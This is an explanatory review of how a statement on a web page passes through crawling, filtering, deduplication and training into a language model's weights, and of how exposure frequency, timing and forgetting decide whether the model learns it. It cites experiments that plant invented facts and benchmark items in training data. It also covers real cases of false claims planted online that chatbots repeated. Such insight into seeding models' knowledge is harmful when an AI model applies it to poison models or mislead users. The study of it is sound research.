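# How the popularity, position, recency and repetition of web text affect what a language model learns from it

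## How a statement on a web page reaches a language model

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. Its predictions depend on its weights, millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. Most of that text comes from the public web. For example, web pages supplied 76 percent of the tokens in the main stage of training for Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

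Anyone can publish a web page containing a statement that a model may later learn. Models learn some of these statements but not others. The difference may depend on how often a statement appears, how popular its page is, how new the statement is, how late in training the model processes it, how near the top of the page it is, and whether other pages contradict it. These factors overlap, and words such as "rank" and "recent" can refer to more than one of them. Following a single statement through the whole process helps distinguish them.

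Suppose someone invents a place and writes on a web page, "The first keeper of the Skellan Point lighthouse was Edith Varrow." No other page mentions the lighthouse or the keeper. This is a planted statement, a claim that a model could have learned only from that page, so researchers can test whether the model learned it.

### From the page to the corpus

First, a crawler, a program that visits web addresses and saves what it finds, has to visit the page. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of pages saved this way. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that one round collected 2.14 billion pages in two weeks, about 0.7 billion of them at addresses that no earlier round had visited. The lighthouse page may be in that round, in a later one, or in none. Popularity could matter here by affecting which pages crawlers visit. If the crawler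 returns to the page, the archive gains another copy.

The crawler saves mostly code, menus and advertisements with some prose in the middle, and extraction software pulls out the prose. The choice of software affects how well a model performs. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained otherwise identical models on differently extracted text and scored them on 22 tasks. Models trained on the output of two strict extraction tools scored 24.1 and 24.5, against 20.7 for one trained on the ready-made text files that Common Crawl supplies. The lighthouse statement will probably survive extraction if it is in the body of an article, but it may be removed if it is in a footer or sidebar.

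Filtering comes next and removes most documents. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls. They dropped addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, then documents that were too short or too long, too full of symbols, too repetitive, or not in English. That left 38.8 billion. None of these rules tests whether a statement is true, though some developers try to assess accuracy. The pipeline in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) follows much the same steps on crawls up to October 2025, but it also uses a language model to score documents for factual accuracy, among other qualities. Such a scorer presumably has little basis for judging statements about a subject as obscure as the lighthouse.

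Deduplication, the removal of verbatim or nearly verbatim copies, shrinks the collection again. Ettinger and colleagues did it in three passes:

- Removing exact copies of whole documents cut the collection to 12.8 billion.
- Removing near-copies, such as one article on several sites with different headers, cut it to 9.8 billion. From each group they kept the copy with the latest crawl date.
- Removing passages of 500 bytes or more that recurred across documents, while keeping at least one occurrence of each, took out 14 percent of the remaining text.

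Most of the pages that crawlers collect are copies. *CuraWeb* (2026), a dataset drawn from twelve years of Common Crawl, started with 184.9 billion documents and had 41.4 billion after removing only exact copies. Developers delete copies partly to limit memorization, and how well that works is discussed with the evidence on frequency. Ten pasted copies of the lighthouse page would be reduced to one. But the sentence about the lighthouse is under 70 bytes long, too short to meet the deduplication thresholds, so ten otherwise different articles containing it would all be kept.

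A second kind of quality filter then scores the remaining pages. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish answers to instructions and well-liked explanations on an internet forum from ordinary web pages, and kept the highest-scoring tenth of documents. Ettinger and colleagues used a similar score to set how many times each page would appear in training. They sorted pages into 24 topics and 20 quality levels. In their example, the bottom 40 percent of pages are dropped and the top 5 percent appear seven times each. The pipeline therefore repeats some pages deliberately after removing accidental copies. A clear, explanatory page about the lighthouse might appear several times, while a badly written one might be left out.

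Finally, the developers mix the web text with other sources. The Olmo 3 mix contained 13.6 percent academic documents, 6.9 percent computer code, smaller shares of mathematics, and 0.04 percent from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks. The team trained many very small models on different mixes and chose the proportions they expected to give the best benchmark results. This raised the share of science and software pages, leaving less room for everything else. At most a third of the 9.67 billion web documents left after deduplication ended up in the mix.

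### From the corpus to the weights

Few developers publish the order in which a model is trained on its texts. One exception is OPEN-1B, a small model built so that outsiders could replay any step of its training (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026, *OPEN-1B*). A random number generator picks a source, then the next document from a shuffled list. The software joins the documents end to end, with a marker between them, and cuts the resulting sequence into windows of 4,096 tokens. A web page from the largest source averages 1,252 tokens, so a window holds about three, and a cut can fall in the middle of a page. For most of the run, each batch contained 1,152 windows, or about 4.7 million tokens, and produced one update of the weights.

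The update works as follows. For every token in the batch, the model gives a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

L(w) = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁; w)

Here w stands for the weights, N for the number of tokens and xₜ for the token at place t. The loss is high where the text surprised the model. The training software calculates in which direction each weight would have to move to lower the loss, and moves it a little that way:

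w ← w − η ∇L(w)

The factor η is the learning rate. Donaghy and colleagues used a refinement that rescales each weight's step by a running record of earlier steps, which leaves the learning rate as the main influence on the step's size. In their run, the learning rate rose to a peak early on and then fell to a tenth of that peak, so a page near the end of training moved the weights less than the same page would have near the peak.

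Each such update on text containing the lighthouse sentence is one exposure. The sentence has about fifteen tokens, roughly one part in 300,000 of the batch. It shifts the weights towards predicting "Edith Varrow" after those particular words, while thousands of other documents shift the same weights in other directions.

OPEN-1B trained for 80,957 updates without repeating a document. It used only 89 percent of each source, so about one document in nine was left out. But Donaghy and colleagues did not remove overlap between their two web collections, so a page in both could reach the model twice as separate entries.

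The formula has no term for the page's address, visitors or date. In a recipe like this one, such facts can influence learning only by affecting which texts enter the corpus, how often and when, or by appearing as words in the text itself. Much of the later evidence depends on which of these routes is involved.

All this describes pretraining, which for Olmo 3 used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The next stage, often called midtraining, is much shorter and uses selected data. Ettinger and colleagues used 100 billion tokens for it. Only 22.4 billion of these came from general web pages, about 18 million documents from a high-quality pool of 965 million, so the lighthouse page could be of high quality and still be left out. Other language models wrote much of the rest, including questions and answers based on Wikipedia passages. A statement in Wikipedia can therefore appear again late in training,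 reworded as a question and answer. The model then trains on long documents, and after that, post-training turns it from a predictor of web text into an assistant. In post-training, the model learns from example conversations, from pairs of better and worse answers, and by trial and error on tasks with rewards. This stage makes little direct use of ordinary web pages.

### Learned in training, or found by search

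A chatbot can also repeat the lighthouse statement without having learned it. Many chatbots search the web while composing an answer. The software adds text from the pages it finds to the model's input, alongside the user's question, and the model draws on that text without any change to its weights.

In the BBC's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (2026), the journalist Thomas Germain showed how quickly this can happen. He ranked himself first among technology reporters at competitive hot-dog eating on his own website, citing a championship that does not exist. Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI summaries in Google Search were repeating the claim. Training takes far too long to explain this. Pretraining and the short stages after it took about 47 days for the larger Olmo 3 model, which was released in late 2025 and trained on web pages no newer than the end of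 2024. Chatbots only sometimes show a link to their source. Germain noted in an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that a conventional search engine at least shows the page behind a claim, so readers can discount a boast that someone makes on their own site.

Other cases are harder to classify. Researchers at Gothenburg University invented an eye disease, "bixonimania", and put fake papers about it online. ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot later presented it as real, according to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026). The chatbots may have learned about the disease in training or found the papers by search. Their answers alone don't show which, but asking the same models with search switched off would.

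Search ranking matters for live search because a chatbot can quote only the pages that its search returns. Its effect on training is much less clear. None of the steps that Ettinger and colleagues describe for web pages uses search rank. Popularity might still affect training indirectly, by influencing which pages the crawler collects or because people copy what they find on popular pages.

### What "rank" and "order" can mean

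Four different things go by these words, and a claim about one of them is not evidence about another.

| Meaning | For the lighthouse page | Where it could have an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Standing on the web | How many sites link to it, how high it comes in search results | The crawler's choice of pages; live search |
| Date of writing (calendar recency) | Whether it dates from 2015 or last month | Which crawls contain it |
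| Place in the training order (training recency) | Whether it falls in update 500 or update 80,000 | The learning rate at that moment; how much training follows |
| Place inside the document | Whether the sentence opens the page or comes after 3,000 words | Extraction; the cuts between windows; the text that precedes it |

Popularity, position, recency and repetition can vary independently. If pretraining data is shuffled randomly, a page from 2015 can come at the very end, after much newer pages. Recency also depends on which date is used. When Ettinger and colleagues kept the latest of several near-copies, they used the crawl date, which can be much later than the date an article was published.

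Frequency is the number of times a model is exposed to a statement over the whole training run. Each exposure has its own source page, date, moment in training and place in a document. Frequency tends to correlate with these properties. Popular claims are copied more often, old claims have had more time to be copied, and pages selected for midtraining may already have appeared in pretraining. Unless researchers hold frequency fixed, a difference between popular and obscure statements may therefore reflect the number of exposures rather than popularity.

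### Three tests of learning

Researchers also mean different things when they report that a model has learned a statement.

The most sensitive test is log probability, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a piece of text. For a phrase of several tokens, it is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. Ettinger and colleagues use a related measure, the negative log probability of a correct answer divided by its length in bytes, because it reveals differences between small models whose answers are no better than chance. A stricter test is verbatim reproduction, in which the model must continue a text word for word from its opening. The third test is recall, in which the model must answer a question worded differently from the source, such as "Who looked after the light at Skellan Point when it opened?"

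Suppose that before training on the page, the model gave "Edith Varrow" a probability of one in a million after the words "The first keeper of the Skellan Point lighthouse was", and afterwards one in ten thousand. The log probability has risen by 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100. The model has learned something, but other names are still much more likely, so it won't complete the sentence correctly or answer a question about who the first keeper was.

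More repetition may bring the completion without the answer. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a single six-sentence biography, always with the facts in the same order. They trained a small model on the biographies 540 times over, until it predicted the first token of each fact with more than 99 percent accuracy. Then they taught it to answer questions about half of the people and asked about the rest. It got 9.7 percent right. (With five differently worded and ordered biographies per person, the figure was 96.6 percent.)

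To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read facts from the model's internal state as it processed a biography. The classifiers could barely detect the employer at the person's name, and could read it only just before the employer's name was due. The model had linked the fact to the sequence of sentences leading up to it, but a question contains only the person's name.

These were small models trained on artificial text, but much larger models also fail to recall facts they have stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to where the fact appears. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third when they had to answer without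 working through intermediate steps first. Rephrasing the question made no significant difference. Failures were more common for rarer facts and for questions that reversed the order of the source by giving the detail and asking for the subject.

That doesn't fit well with the simple idea that a model knows only the exact words in its training data. The likely reason for the difference is that facts from Wikipedia appear on the web in many wordings, while each of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people was described in only one. A lighthouse keeper mentioned on a single page is more like the invented people.

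## What one exposure does to a model, and how the effect fades

One exposure shifts a model slightly towards "Edith Varrow", but later updates on other text can undo the shift. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured both effects update by update in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, and several later studies reuse their texts.

Chang and colleagues used OLMo, an earlier family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute had published the training data in its original order, along with checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. The researchers could therefore resume a training run almost exactly where it had left off. They did this for models with 1 billion (1B) and 7 billion (7B) weights, each after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens.

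The researchers inserted 120 passages into this training that GPT-4 had written about fictional things, such as a government of Mars under a prime minister called Zorgon. Forty passages appeared once, forty appeared ten times word for word, and forty ten times in different wordings, with 100 updates between appearances. Each passage took up part of one sequence in a batch of about 4.2 million tokens. Training then continued on ordinary text for another 1,500 updates.

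Each passage came with 15 test sentences whose final phrase the model had to predict. Five were exact copies of sentences in the passage, five reworded those sentences, and five combined facts from different parts of the passage.

### The jump after an exposure

Let ℓ(t) be the log probability of the missing phrase at update t. It peaks some updates after the exposure, because the training software carries part of each update over into the next ones. Chang and colleagues therefore looked for the highest value in the 50 updates after an exposure. If the i-th exposure comes at update tᵢ and the peak at pᵢ, the effectivity of that exposure is the height of the jump:

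Eᵢ = ℓ(pᵢ) − ℓ(tᵢ)

Their other measure, retainability, is the fraction of the total gain that remains t updates after the peak that follows the last exposure, number n:

R(t) = [ℓ(pₙ + t) − ℓ(t₁)] / [ℓ(pₙ) − ℓ(t₁)]

R equals 1 at the peak and 0 when the log probability has returned to its value before the first exposure. In the earlier example, the probability of "Edith Varrow" rose from one in a million to one in ten thousand. If it then falls to one in a hundred thousand, half of the gain in log probability is left, so R is 0.5.

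Every exposure produced a clear jump, followed by a decline. The jumps were largest on the copied test sentences, smaller on the reworded ones and smallest on those that combined facts. A passage's first exposure had the largest effect, and later ones had roughly equal effects. Verbatim repetition gave bigger jumps than rewording did, even on the reworded test sentences, but the model lost those gains faster. By the end of the measurements, the passages repeated verbatim and the reworded passages were at similar levels.

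The jumps were also larger in the 7B model than in the 1B model. Chang and colleagues measured only log probability and did not ask the models to write answers.

### Whether a longer-trained model learns more from an exposure

Chang and colleagues found that a model did not pick up new facts more easily after more training. The jumps after an exposure were no larger at 1.5 trillion tokens of training than at 170 billion, even when they gave all three checkpoints the same learning rate. They suggest that longer training helps because it exposes the model to more facts more often, not because the model gets better at learning each one.

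Later studies disagree with this finding in both directions. In *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) inserted the same kind of fictional passages ten times while training OLMo checkpoints further on biomedical abstracts. Checkpoints from late in pretraining gained less from the passages than earlier ones and lost more of their general ability. The pattern held at several learning rates and batch sizes, and on web text.

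Part of each layer works like a store of vectors, which the model mixes in varying proportions. As pretraining goes on, the model relies on fewer of these vectors, and Kim and colleagues' explanation is that new facts may therefore keep overwriting the same ones. To test this, they boosted the least active half of the vectors in a finished model. It then learned more and forgot less, though a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining still did better. They measured learning and forgetting in further training on a new corpus, and they leave open whether the same decline occurs within ordinary pretraining.

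Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found the opposite in much smaller models, most with 44 million weights. They trained the models from scratch on biographies of invented people, worded differently each time. The models soon learned which employers and birthplaces were common, then stalled for a long time before learning facts about individuals. With more people in the data, and so fewer exposures to each, the stall lasted almost proportionally longer.

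During the stall, the models were developing a way to carry a person's name forward to the point where they must predict the fact. Until they can do this, an error in predicting the employer hardly changes the weights that respond to the name. When Zucchet and colleagues restarted training with attention patterns (the settings that control which earlier words the model draws on) taken from a trained model, the stall disappeared, which supports this explanation. When they presented groups of people one after another, the models learned later groups more easily, until the falling learning rate made the updates too small.

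These results can be reconciled. A 7B model has presumably learned how to connect names with facts well before it has read 170 billion tokens, so Chang and colleagues would have missed the improvement that Zucchet and colleagues saw. Their 1B model did behave erratically at that point, and they suggest that a smaller model may need more training before it acquires facts stably. *LMEnt* (2025) counted correct answers instead, and found that a 1B model newly learned the most facts in the last stretch of training, when the learning rate was lowest, but those answers may reflect many earlier exposures as well as the latest one.

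### How the gain fades

The loss is fast at first and then slows. When Chang and colleagues plotted retainability against the logarithm of the number of updates since the peak, the points fell roughly on a straight line:

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a log₁₀(t₂ / t₁)

The slope a is the decay constant. A value of 0.25 means that each tenfold increase in elapsed time costs a quarter of the original gain. These are the constants for checkpoints at about 500 billion tokens, where the small batch is a sixteenth of the usual size:

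| Test sentences | Repeated passages | 7B | 1B | 7B, small batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | Verbatim | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Copied | Reworded | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Reworded | Verbatim | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Reworded | Reworded | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Combining facts | Verbatim | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Combining facts | Reworded | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.26 |

Chang and colleagues conclude that models tend to forget reworded passages more slowly than passages repeated word for word, and offer this as one reason why deduplication improves models. Only the 7B column of the three supports this conclusion, so the advantage may depend on the training set-up.

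The model also seemed to forget verbatim passages more slowly at the latest 7B checkpoint, where the constant for copied sentences was 0.20. By then the learning rate had fallen to about a third of its value at the earliest checkpoint, so training on other text made smaller updates, which do less damage to what the model has already learned. The slowdown disappeared when the learning rate was the same at every checkpoint.

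Calculations with these constants need base-ten logarithms, as the paper's appendix shows. For verbatim passages and copied sentences in the 7B model, the appendix reports that the line reaches zero when the log of the number of tokens is 11.02. In base ten that is 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 updates. With natural logarithms it would be about 61,000 tokens, a small fraction of a single batch.

So the line for this case is R(t) = 0.25 log₁₀(25,000 / t). Suppose ten copies of the lighthouse page have raised the probability of "Edith Varrow" from one in a million to one in ten thousand, and the model never sees the page again:

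| Updates since the peak | Tokens since the peak | Gain remaining | Probability of "Edith Varrow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42 million | 85% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 100 | 420 million | 60% | 1 in 63,000 |
| 1,000 | 4.2 billion | 35% | 1 in 200,000 |
| 10,000 | 42 billion | 10% | 1 in 630,000 |
| 25,000 | 105 billion | 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Only the first three rows fall within the period that Chang and colleagues measured.

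They fitted a straight line in the logarithm of time, so the remaining gain falls by the same amount with every tenfold increase in time and eventually reaches zero. They call this a power law, but under a power law the remaining gain would shrink by the same proportion each time and never reach zero. The two curves are hard to tell apart over 1,500 updates, but a power law through the table's values at 100 and 1,000 updates would still leave about 16 percent of the gain at 25,000.

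Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, tracked forgetting in OLMo-7B for that long. They inserted the questions and answers of four benchmarks into its training data, four times each, which raised its accuracy on them by an average of 17 percentage points. After 25,000 more updates, the model had lost 87 percent of that gain. The remaining 13 percent is closer to the power law than to the straight line, though accuracy and log probability don't necessarily fade at the same rate. The result at least shows that the effect keeps fading well beyond the period that Chang and colleagues measured.

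Weight decay, a routine step that shrinks every weight slightly at each update, accounts for part of the loss. After T updates, the fraction of an earlier update's direct contribution that survives is

(1 − η₁λ)(1 − η₂λ) … (1 − η_Tλ)

where η is the learning rate at each update and λ sets the strength of the decay. With λ at 0.1, a common choice, and the learning rate of the 500-billion-token checkpoint, about 55 percent would survive 25,000 updates. Actual forgetting is faster than that. Bordt and colleagues found that stronger weight decay speeds it up, but that it happens without weight decay too. New text matters as well: when they kept training a small model on the same 100 million tokens, forgetting stopped before the effect was gone.

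*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) found the same pattern in a newer model. It trained an OLMo-2 model with 1.5 billion weights from scratch and swapped in whole batches of ordinary text at nine points in training. The model predicted each batch best about 25 updates after seeing it. Its predictions then worsened until they were no better than those of a model that had never seen the batch.

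### The learnability threshold

If the gain from an exposure eventually disappears, gains can accumulate only when the model sees the statement again before the earlier gain is gone. Chang and colleagues call the longest interval that allows this the learnability threshold. If a statement recurs at longer intervals, the model starts from nothing at each exposure and never learns it, however long training lasts. They propose this as the reason language models know so little about obscure subjects.

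Chang and colleagues estimate the threshold by extending the fitted line until it reaches zero, at more than fifteen times the length of their measurements. Because the time scale is logarithmic, small errors in the line change the estimate a lot. With a decay constant of 0.25, raising the whole line by 0.05 multiplies the estimated threshold by 1.6. For the 7B model, the estimates range from about 70 billion tokens to more than a trillion, depending on the checkpoint, the wording and the test. Chang and colleagues warn that the true threshold may differ from these values and probably varies between facts, for instance with the number of related facts in the corpus. If forgetting follows a power law instead, there is no sharp threshold, and the effect shrinks gradually until almost nothing is left after very long intervals.

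Nobody has measured the threshold for Olmo 3. If it were 105 billion tokens, a statement would need about 56 evenly spaced exposures over the model's 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining to keep the gaps between them within the threshold.

Staying within the threshold may not be enough either. Suppose that successive jumps add up and that each fades along the line above. With one exposure every 2,500 updates, the remains of all earlier jumps total at most 0.86 of a jump when the next exposure arrives. With one every 250 updates, they level off at 10.5 jumps. If each jump multiplies the probability of a phrase by 1.6, the phrase settles at about 1.5 times its original probability in the first case and about 140 times in the second. Chang and colleagues expect any fact within the threshold to eventually become probable enough for the model to state it. On this arithmetic, a fact near the threshold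 would level off well below that probability.

Larger models appear to have longer thresholds. For verbatim passages and copied sentences, the line for the 1B model reaches zero at about 40 billion tokens, and the line for the 7B model at about 105 billion. Bordt and colleagues found a stronger effect of size: the 7B model needed about 5.9 times as many tokens as the 1B model to forget the same proportion, which is also the ratio of their sizes. Longer thresholds would fit the finding in *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) that larger models do better mainly on rare facts.

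Batch size has an even larger effect on the estimates. When Chang and colleagues cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, each exposure produced a bigger jump, but the 7B line reached zero after about 2.8 billion tokens instead of 105 billion. Most of that 37-fold difference arises because the smaller batch fits sixteen times as many updates into the same amount of text. The crossing point in updates fell only from 25,000 to about 11,000. Tokens are still the relevant unit for a web statement, because batch size does not change how often the statement recurs in the corpus. Chang and colleagues compared only these two sizes, and resetting the optimizer for the small-batch runs made the first updates unstable.

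### Tests of the threshold

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found a sharp cut-off without extrapolating. They mixed biographies of invented people into educational web text in varying proportions. When biographies of 320,000 people made up 20 percent of the training text, a model with 70 million weights learned almost nothing about them, even after seeing each person's biography about 3,000 times in varying words. Above 30 percent, its accuracy rose steadily. For a model with 410 million weights, trained on biographies of four times as many people, accuracy rose from near zero when biographies made up 30 percent of the text to 80 percent when they made up 40 percent.

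This confirms that below some frequency, more training may not help. Gu and colleagues attribute the cut-off to limited capacity instead. A small model can store only so much, and training fills that capacity with whatever most improves its predictions overall, which leaves out facts that appear too rarely to improve them much. The cut-off falls as models grow, as we would expect if this explanation is right. But forgetting could produce the same pattern, because lowering the biographies' share also lengthens the interval between exposures, and larger models forget more slowly.

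Bordt and Pawelczyk asked how much exposure is enough. They took four of the fictional texts from Chang and colleagues and had a language model reword each one 10,000 times. Every 1,000 updates, a program measured the probability that the model in training gave to the correct answers to questions about the texts, then adjusted how many rewordings it inserted to keep that probability rising steadily. By the end, it had inserted about 6.5 million tokens per text, 0.003 percent of all the training data, and the trained model answered 25 percent of the questions correctly. If each rewording was a few hundred tokens long, there were more than 6,000 exposures per text, on average fewer than 20 updates apart, which is far below any estimate of the threshold. The figure is not a minimum, since the program spread its insertions over the whole run and the rewordings may have been less informative than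 natural text.

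## How often a statement appears, and in how many wordings

The gain from each exposure fades, so a model should learn frequent statements better than rare ones. Trained models clearly show this pattern. It is harder to tell whether frequency itself is the cause, and whether fifty copies of one page have the same effect as fifty pages by different writers.

### Frequency and recall in finished models

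Counting how often a fact appears in a corpus is hard because writers word the same fact in many ways. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, instead counted documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. This method is rough. When they checked one such document for each of 300 questions, 33 percent of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27 percent contained something relevant.

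The counts still predicted accuracy well. BLOOM, an open model from 2022 with 176 billion weights, answered about 25 percent of trivia questions correctly when around ten documents mentioned both names, and more than 55 percent when around 10,000 did. Counting the documents that mention either name alone predicted accuracy less well, and did not predict it at all for questions whose two names appeared together fewer than five times. Many pages about Skellan Point would therefore do little to teach a model who the first keeper was, unless they also named Edith Varrow.

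GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, though they still failed to recall rarer facts more often than common ones. An earlier estimate by Kandpal and colleagues now looks too pessimistic. Accuracy on rare facts rose so slowly with model size that they thought a model might need a quadrillion weights to do well on them.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, measured how this relation changed during training. They tested checkpoints of OLMo-7B on 1,197 facts in twelve languages and counted documents in much the same way. The correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of recalling it was weak after 41 billion tokens, strong after 125 billion, and 0.93 after 1.7 trillion. Accuracy in English reached about 80 percent after 209 billion tokens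 and then hardly rose.

Frequency is a much weaker guide to whether the model recalls any single fact. Liu and colleagues looked for the document count that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it did not. For English, this cut-off was 108 documents, and it was right for 82 percent of facts. But the model recalled about 80 percent of the English facts, so guessing that it recalled all of them would have worked almost as well.

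The rule was less accurate in some other languages. In Catalan, the model recalled 384 facts that fell below the cut-off. Liu and colleagues found that most such facts were common in English and that the model had carried them over into the other language. This happened mainly with certain kinds of facts about named people and places. A statement's frequency in one language can therefore understate how often a model has seen the same fact.

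*LMEnt* provides more exact counts because its index records every passage that refers to a person, place or thing, even if the passage only calls a football club "the team". Its models, which have up to 1 billion weights, trained only on English Wikipedia. They answered 66 percent of questions correctly when the subject and answer often appeared together, but only 7.4 percent of all questions, most of which concerned obscure subjects.

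Larger models did better on facts that appeared in at least 100 passages, but hardly better on rarer ones. Christoph and colleagues, however, found that size helps mainly with rare facts. Both could be true if extra size helps most with facts that a smaller model narrowly fails to learn. For a small model trained only on Wikipedia, those may be fairly common facts.

*LMEnt* also compared checkpoints 20,000 updates apart and found changes that frequency alone does not explain. Among facts that appeared more than 1,000 times in the text between two checkpoints, the model forgot 5.2 percent, meaning it answered correctly at the earlier checkpoint and wrongly at the later one. Among facts that appeared one to ten times, it learned 8 percent. One reason may be that a model can forget only what it knew before, and it knows more of the frequent facts. An answer that was barely right or wrong can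 also flip without much change in what the model has stored.

How texts refer to a fact may matter too. Among facts that appeared more than 1,000 times, those the model got right had a larger share of passages that named both the subject and the answer instead of using a pronoun or description. Nobody has yet tested this by rewriting the passages and retraining the model.

### A formula for frequency and size

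Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined frequency and model size in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from very broad ones to some with fewer than 50 publications. Software then checked the title, authors, year and other details of 8,913 references against public databases and gave each a score from 0 to 1. For the 16 models in their main analysis, which ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion weights, the scores roughly followed

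quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of weights, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the curve to the data. The formula explained 60 percent of the variation across the 16 models, and 74 to 94 percent within a single family of models.

In the steep middle part of the curve, having ten times as many weights raised the score by about 0.22 in three of the four families. Having ten times as many works on the topic raised it by about 0.08. On these figures, asking about a topic with a tenth as many works lowers the score about as much as using a model with 44 percent as many weights.

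Smith and colleagues explain this with an idea from research on how networks store information. A model holds far more facts than it has independent directions in which to store them, so the facts overlap and interfere with each other. It can recall a fact when the fact's signal is stronger than the interference:

s(f) > 1/√N

Here f is the fact's frequency, s is the strength of its signal, and N is the number of directions available. More exposures strengthen the signal, and a larger model has more directions, which reduces the interference. Smith and colleagues say their data fit this account but don't rule out others.

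The number of works on a topic is also an indirect measure of frequency. A larger literature contains more distinct references and more mentions of each, and the models could choose whichever ten they had learned best. The formula therefore predicts how well a model has learned a topic, but not whether it will reproduce a particular statement.

### Why these correlations do not settle the cause

Frequent facts are often about well-known subjects, so there are many related facts to connect them to. People also state them in many wordings, including as questions and answers, and some are easy to guess. In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) found that models could guess some invented people's nationalities from their names without having trained on any text about those people. When a model answers a common question correctly, repetition may therefore be only one of several reasons.

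Kandpal and colleagues checked whether the questions about rare facts were simply harder. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. But the people could see the background text they needed, so the check shows that the questions were not hard to understand, rather than that the facts were equally easy to learn.

In a stronger second check, they chose 100 questions from each frequency band and deleted from a web corpus every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer of any of these questions. This removed about 30 percent of the corpus. They then trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on the rest. It did much worse than a model trained on the full corpus when questions had many relevant documents before the deletion. Both models did badly on questions that had only a few to begin with.

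So the documents do cause the recall. But because the researchers deleted all the documents for each question, their experiment doesn't show how recall would change if the same fact appeared 10 times instead of 100. To find that out, researchers have to choose the number of appearances themselves.

### The Hubble models

Wei and colleagues inserted texts into the training data at random frequencies. They trained pairs of models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens of web text. In each pair, the standard model trained on the web text alone, and the other trained on the same text with insertions. For most kinds of text, they randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Because the assignment was random, items that appeared 64 times were on average no easier or more famous than those that appeared once.

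The inserted texts included:

- passages from books and from recent Wikipedia articles;
- biographies of invented people, and opening passages of real court cases;
- chat conversations;
- questions and answers from benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models.

Each copy was a separate document placed between two ordinary ones, and the software never split it. Wei and colleagues removed 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the insertions to keep the copy counts accurate. Together, the insertions made up 0.08 percent of the smaller corpus and 0.016 percent of the larger one.

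One test used log probability. Take one text that the researchers inserted and one that they did not, both at random from the same collection. How often does the model give the inserted text the higher log probability per token? A model that had learned nothing would do so 50 percent of the time. These are the results for the models trained on 500 billion tokens:

| Model and text | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
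|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, passages from little-read books | 54% | 56% | 73% | >99% | 100% |
| 8B, invented biographies | 54% | 65% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 8B, benchmark questions | 53% | 63% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| 1B, passages from little-read books | 52% | 50% | 55% | 73% | >99% |
| 1B, invented biographies | 51% | 56% | 70% | 93% | 100% |
| 1B, benchmark questions | 50% | 52% | 57% | 75% | 100% |

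This test detected almost no trace of texts inserted only once. The standard 8B model, which had trained on none of the insertions, scored between 46 and 55 percent on the same groups of texts, so the single-copy results are hard to tell from chance. By 64 copies, the 8B model trained on the insertions separated inserted from uninserted texts almost perfectly. The 1B model needed roughly four times as many copies to reach the same level. According to Smith and colleagues, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had already found in 2022 that memorization increases with both model size and the number of copies. The random assignment in Hubble shows that additional copies cause the increase in memorization.

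Other tests gave different thresholds. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, including benchmark questions just once each raised average accuracy on three benchmarks. These averages cover many questions, so they can reveal an effect too small to see in one text. Four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably raised the log probability the 8B model assigned to it. But the model needed 16 copies to reproduce passages word for word more often than a model that had never trained on them. In this test, the model received the first 50 tokens of a passage and had to produce the next 100 exactly.

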